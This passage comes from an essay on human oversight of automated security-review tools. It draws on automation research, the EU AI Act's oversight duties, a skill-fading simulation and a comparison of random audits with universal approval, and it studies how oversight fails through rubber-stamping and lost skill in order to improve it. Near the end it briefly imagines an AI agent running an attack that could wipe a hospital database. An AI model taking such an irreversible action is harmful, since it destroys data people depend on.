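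A third reviewer is fast and expert, but their objections change nothing, because the tool has already e-mailed the maintainer or a manager releases every batch anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and compare them to a stop button that doesn't work. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash, though this result doesn't show whether such overseers catch fewer errors. The third reviewer's objections could still be useful if someone counted them and used them to improve the tool, but the reviewer would then be auditing the tool rather than approving its results.

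### Monitoring a machine that does the job better

Those three reviewers could all do better under a better manager. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes a problem that comes from automation itself. Her subject was industrial plants and aircraft, and her argument about monitoring runs roughly as follows:

1. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than a person.
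2. The company then asks a person to monitor whether the machine is working properly.
3. The machine decides faster and takes more into account than the person can, so the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules.
4. The person can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, and has to use the same judgement that the company considered inadequate for the task.

She concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

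The third step doesn't hold for a reported crash, because a reviewer can check the crash by running one file. The argument applies much better to "harmless" and "nothing found" verdicts.

Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge also says that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a display where little happens for only about half an hour. The airport screeners searched for an hour without getting worse, which suggests that the limit depends on the task, since they always had another image to judge. The limit probably matters more for someone supervising an overnight penetration test than for someone reviewing findings. Making the person keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer can probably tick a required box with as little attention.

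She warns against keeping people alert by making the machine fail more often, because they would then stop trusting it. This is a fair objection to planting errors in a reviewer's work, but airports avoid the problem by telling screeners immediately when an image was planted. A security team could do the same.

### Blame without control

A reviewer with little control can still take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

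Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room directly showed the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident.

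The reviewer with 40 seconds per finding is in a similar position. Suppose the tool marks a serious flaw "harmless", the reviewer accepts that verdict along with 719 others that day, and an attacker later uses the flaw. The record shows the reviewer's name beside the verdict but not the name of the manager who set the quota. Elish chose a few well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so they show that this happens but not how often. Her argument is also about who gets the blame, not whether the reviewer prevents any errors.

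### Oversight as a licence for bad tools

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, looked at 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that a person have discretion to depart from the machine's advice, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all three approaches make matters worse:

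1. The policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. The condition therefore leaves the risk in place.
4. But it makes the algorithms look safe and moves the blame to front-line staff.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Green cites London police who judged facial-recognition matches correct at three times the true rate, and American judges who often overrode advice to release defendants, typically with harmful results. He also mentions contrary evidence from a study in which staff using a child-welfare algorithm overrode many of its errors.

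Much of this evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can test when the decision is made. A security reviewer can often run the exploit, so Green's premise is weaker for reproducible findings. The Microsoft trial suggests that it is stronger for "harmless" verdicts.

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm makes a particular decision. His criticism therefore applies to approval and largely not to audits. He doesn't want to abandon human judgement. His alternative, "institutional oversight", would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, including evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to approve it before the agency could use it. A company that runs a code scanner has no electorate to consult, but it could still produce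 evidence that its human oversight works.

### Four conditions and a test

Sterz and colleagues set out what an overseer needs. They consider a person effective if and only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | Meaning | A reviewer who fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | One whose objections change nothing |
| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the situation and what to do about it | One who has no time to test a finding or can't reproduce it |
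| Self-control | Can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | One who is exhausted after a night shift |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce the risk | One whose bonus depends on closing cases |

The last two conditions supply what is missing from the argument that a person's presence is enough for oversight. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three together make someone morally responsible. If they are right, it is wrong to blame a reviewer who lacks power or knowledge, which supports Elish's argument.

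It is harder to tell whether a condition is met. The radiologists who missed 30% of the planted cancers during their normal work were trained professionals who could call patients back, but it is unclear whether they had "sufficient" knowledge of the situation. Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep such terms vague because different settings need different levels of protection. To find out whether its review is failing, a team needs to plant errors and measure how many its reviewers miss. The conditions can then help the team work out why.

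The conditions also help with designing the overseer's job. Someone who both uses the tool's results and oversees the tool, such as a release manager who wants to ship the software on Friday, may have conflicting goals. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, recommends stimulating work and autonomy, but acknowledges that good design may not stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

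Sterz and colleagues reply to Green that people have caught machines' errors in several studies, and that design can improve their chances of doing so. In one method, the machine produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and a person picks from the set if it has more than one answer. This made joint decisions more accurate on some tasks. A security tool could use the same method to rate severity, involving a reviewer only when the set contains more than one rating, such as "high" and "critical". But the probability is guaranteed only as long as new cases resemble the old ones, and attackers keep changing their methods.

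Eigner and colleagues also save people's attention for what software can't settle. Their starting point is that a tool confirms only what it ran, which may differ from what the author claimed. Memory-error detectors have the same limit, since they confirm an error and not an attack. In their framework a person makes decisions at four points:

- before the run, they state the claims and what would count as confirming them
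- after the tools have run, they check how the software interpreted each claim
- after an audit, they decide what to do about each mismatch between claim and test
- at the end, they confirm doubtful entries in the record of who decided what

Eigner and colleagues describe a small run with two claims, one of which was ambiguous. The system split the ambiguous claim into two readings, then proved one and refuted the other. The example is useful but gives no error rate for the people making the decisions.

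Green would accept human oversight that is backed by evidence, so his remaining dispute with the defenders of oversight is over who has to supply that evidence. For security reviews, it seems reasonable to expect it from whoever relies on the reviewers. A company that tells its customers "a person checks every finding" should be able to say how many deliberately planted errors that person catches.

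### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the current text, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
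- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop

Gan and Gan summarise Article 26 as requiring organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A reviewer whose objections change nothing clearly fails this standard. It is less clear whether a reviewer who spends 40 seconds on each finding fails it, because Article 14 sets no minimum time. The article's provision on automation bias is also weak because it relies on awareness, which may do little when even training does not seem to prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A quota set by the reviewer's employer would be one such cause.

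None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) says one reason for the delay is that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready.

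Most security assessment tools will probably fall outside these duties even then. Searching code for flaws is not in itself one of the fields that Cuatrecasas mentions. A tool could also be high-risk as a safety component, but the 2026 regulation limits that term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Under recital 55 of the original Act, components used solely for cybersecurity in critical infrastructure should not count as safety components.

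A tool that used its findings to rate individual programmers might be an exception, because it could count as an employment system. General-purpose agents can also be covered. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, the stricter duties will apply to providers of these agents unless they consistently exclude high-risk uses in documentation, marketing and contracts. For most security teams, though, Article 14 is a voluntary checklist. The Act's AI literacy provision does apply to them, because it covers everyone who provides or uses AI systems at work. The 2026 regulation softened that provision, which now requires measures to support staff in learning about AI instead of ensuring that they understand it.

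Data protection law restricts significant decisions about people that a machine makes alone, so it has its own test of meaningful human involvement. Green describes guidance from EU data protection authorities in 2018 and the UK regulator in 2020. Both say that a reviewer must weigh the machine's advice alongside all other available information, and warn that decisions may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. This could matter for a security tool that suspends employees' accounts, for example.

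Reviewers' rate of agreement with the machine is a poor test of a security review. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, a perfect reviewer agrees with 99% of them and has a 13% chance of raising no objection in 200 verdicts. In that case, their record would be identical to that of a reviewer who accepts everything. Green adds that pressure to override more often does not help if people tend to override the wrong decisions. Planting known errors among the verdicts would distinguish a perfect reviewer from a careless one much faster.

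### Losing the skill to check

A competent reviewer may not stay competent. Bainbridge noted a concern that the people monitoring the automated plants of her day had learned their skills by running them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. Security reviewers who learned by finding flaws themselves could likewise be followed by reviewers who lack their skills.

Gan and Gan built a model of an organisation whose staff work with an automated checker that sometimes fails. The staff's ability to detect errors depends on three independent sources of evidence, and the squares of their d′ values add up:

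d′² = basic evidence + trained skill + automated checker

The basic evidence is fixed at 0.25 and the false-alarm rate at 5%. Trained skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice and training. The organisation chooses the amount that minimises its total cost, including the harm from missed errors. The table shows the results for three checkers of different quality, each of which fails after working normally for a long time.

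| Checker's d′² | Trained skill kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

d′ is √(0.25 + 0.48 + 16) = 4.09 while the best checker works. When the checker fails, d′ drops to √(0.25 + 0.48) = 0.85, and staff catch about one error in five.

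The organisation lets trained skill decline because it adds little to detection while the checker works. Raising trained skill from 0.48 to 1.48 would increase detection by only 0.2 percentage points with the best checker, compared with 10 points with the weakest. The managers in the model make this choice even though they foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error.

A better checker still lowers the total number of misses. The organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors on average across working and failed periods, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. But during failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. The averages assume that errors are no more common during failures. Whether the higher miss rate during failures is acceptable depends on how bad an error would be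 at that time.

These results come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions about costs, how quickly skill fades and how often the checker fails. They show how a better tool could weaken its reviewers, but not how large the effect is in practice.

The closest real evidence comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy at several centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After the centres introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The doctors may have lost some skill, but they may also have made less effort, or their patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. An observational study alone can't separate these explanations. The rate also doesn't measure what share of adenomas the doctors missed.

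Other industries require regular practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming normal duty. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings every 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations copy the reactor rules by setting a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic test on cases with known answers, and supervised work for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on how many errors staff need to catch, not on hours worked.

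Retraining people after the checker fails may come too late. Suppose skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Staff then need 1.37 times the required skill (1/0.9³) when the checker fails to still have enough in the last period before the training helps. In the meantime, they can lower their threshold for objecting. In the model, accepting false alarms on 20% of correct items instead of 5% raises detection with the best checker from 21.5% to 50.6% when it first fails, but staff then have four times as many false alarms to handle.

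### Random audit or universal approval

A well-designed random audit can be better oversight than approving every result, depending on how much time the reviewers have. Suppose a tool issues 10,000 verdicts and a team has 111 hours to review them. The team can spend 40 seconds on every verdict or 30 minutes on each of 222 chosen at random.

Suppose also that 100 verdicts are wrong, 20 of them visibly and 80 in ways that only a test would reveal. The hurried reviewer catches half of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones. The auditors can't see the machine's verdicts. They catch 83% of all the errors in their sample, the same rate as analysts in the Microsoft trial who worked without the AI's verdicts. Then a new version of the tool makes ten times as many hidden errors.

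| | Old version: 100 wrong | New version: 820 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught by approving all 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors caught by auditing 222 | 2 | 15 |

With the old version of the tool, universal approval catches five times as many errors as the audit, so even a hurried look at everything may be worthwhile for a team that wants to stop individual mistakes. But the reviewer who approves everything catches ten errors with either version, and so has no sign that the tool has become eight times worse. The auditors can tell, because the number of errors they catch rises from about 2 to about 15.

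An audit also makes it easier to meet the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set. The auditors have time to reproduce a finding, and nobody has to sign off on 720 verdicts a day that they can't properly check. If the auditors work without seeing the machine's verdict, they also get the unaided practice that maintains their skills.

The case for approving each result is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. If an AI agent is about to run an attack that could wipe a hospital's database, an audit the following week would come too late. The person affected by a decision may also have a claim to have someone review their own case. Article 14 requires something similar for certain biometric systems. With some exceptions for policing and border control, two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, so checking a sample would not be enough. An audit of a small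 sample would also probably miss a single critical flaw among the 10,000 verdicts.

A team can use both methods by having people approve the actions that could do irreversible damage and audit a random sample of the rest. The audit protects users only if the team holds back the batch until the audit is finished and then acts on the result. Before drawing the sample, the team therefore has to decide what error rate would stop the tool and give someone the authority to stop it.
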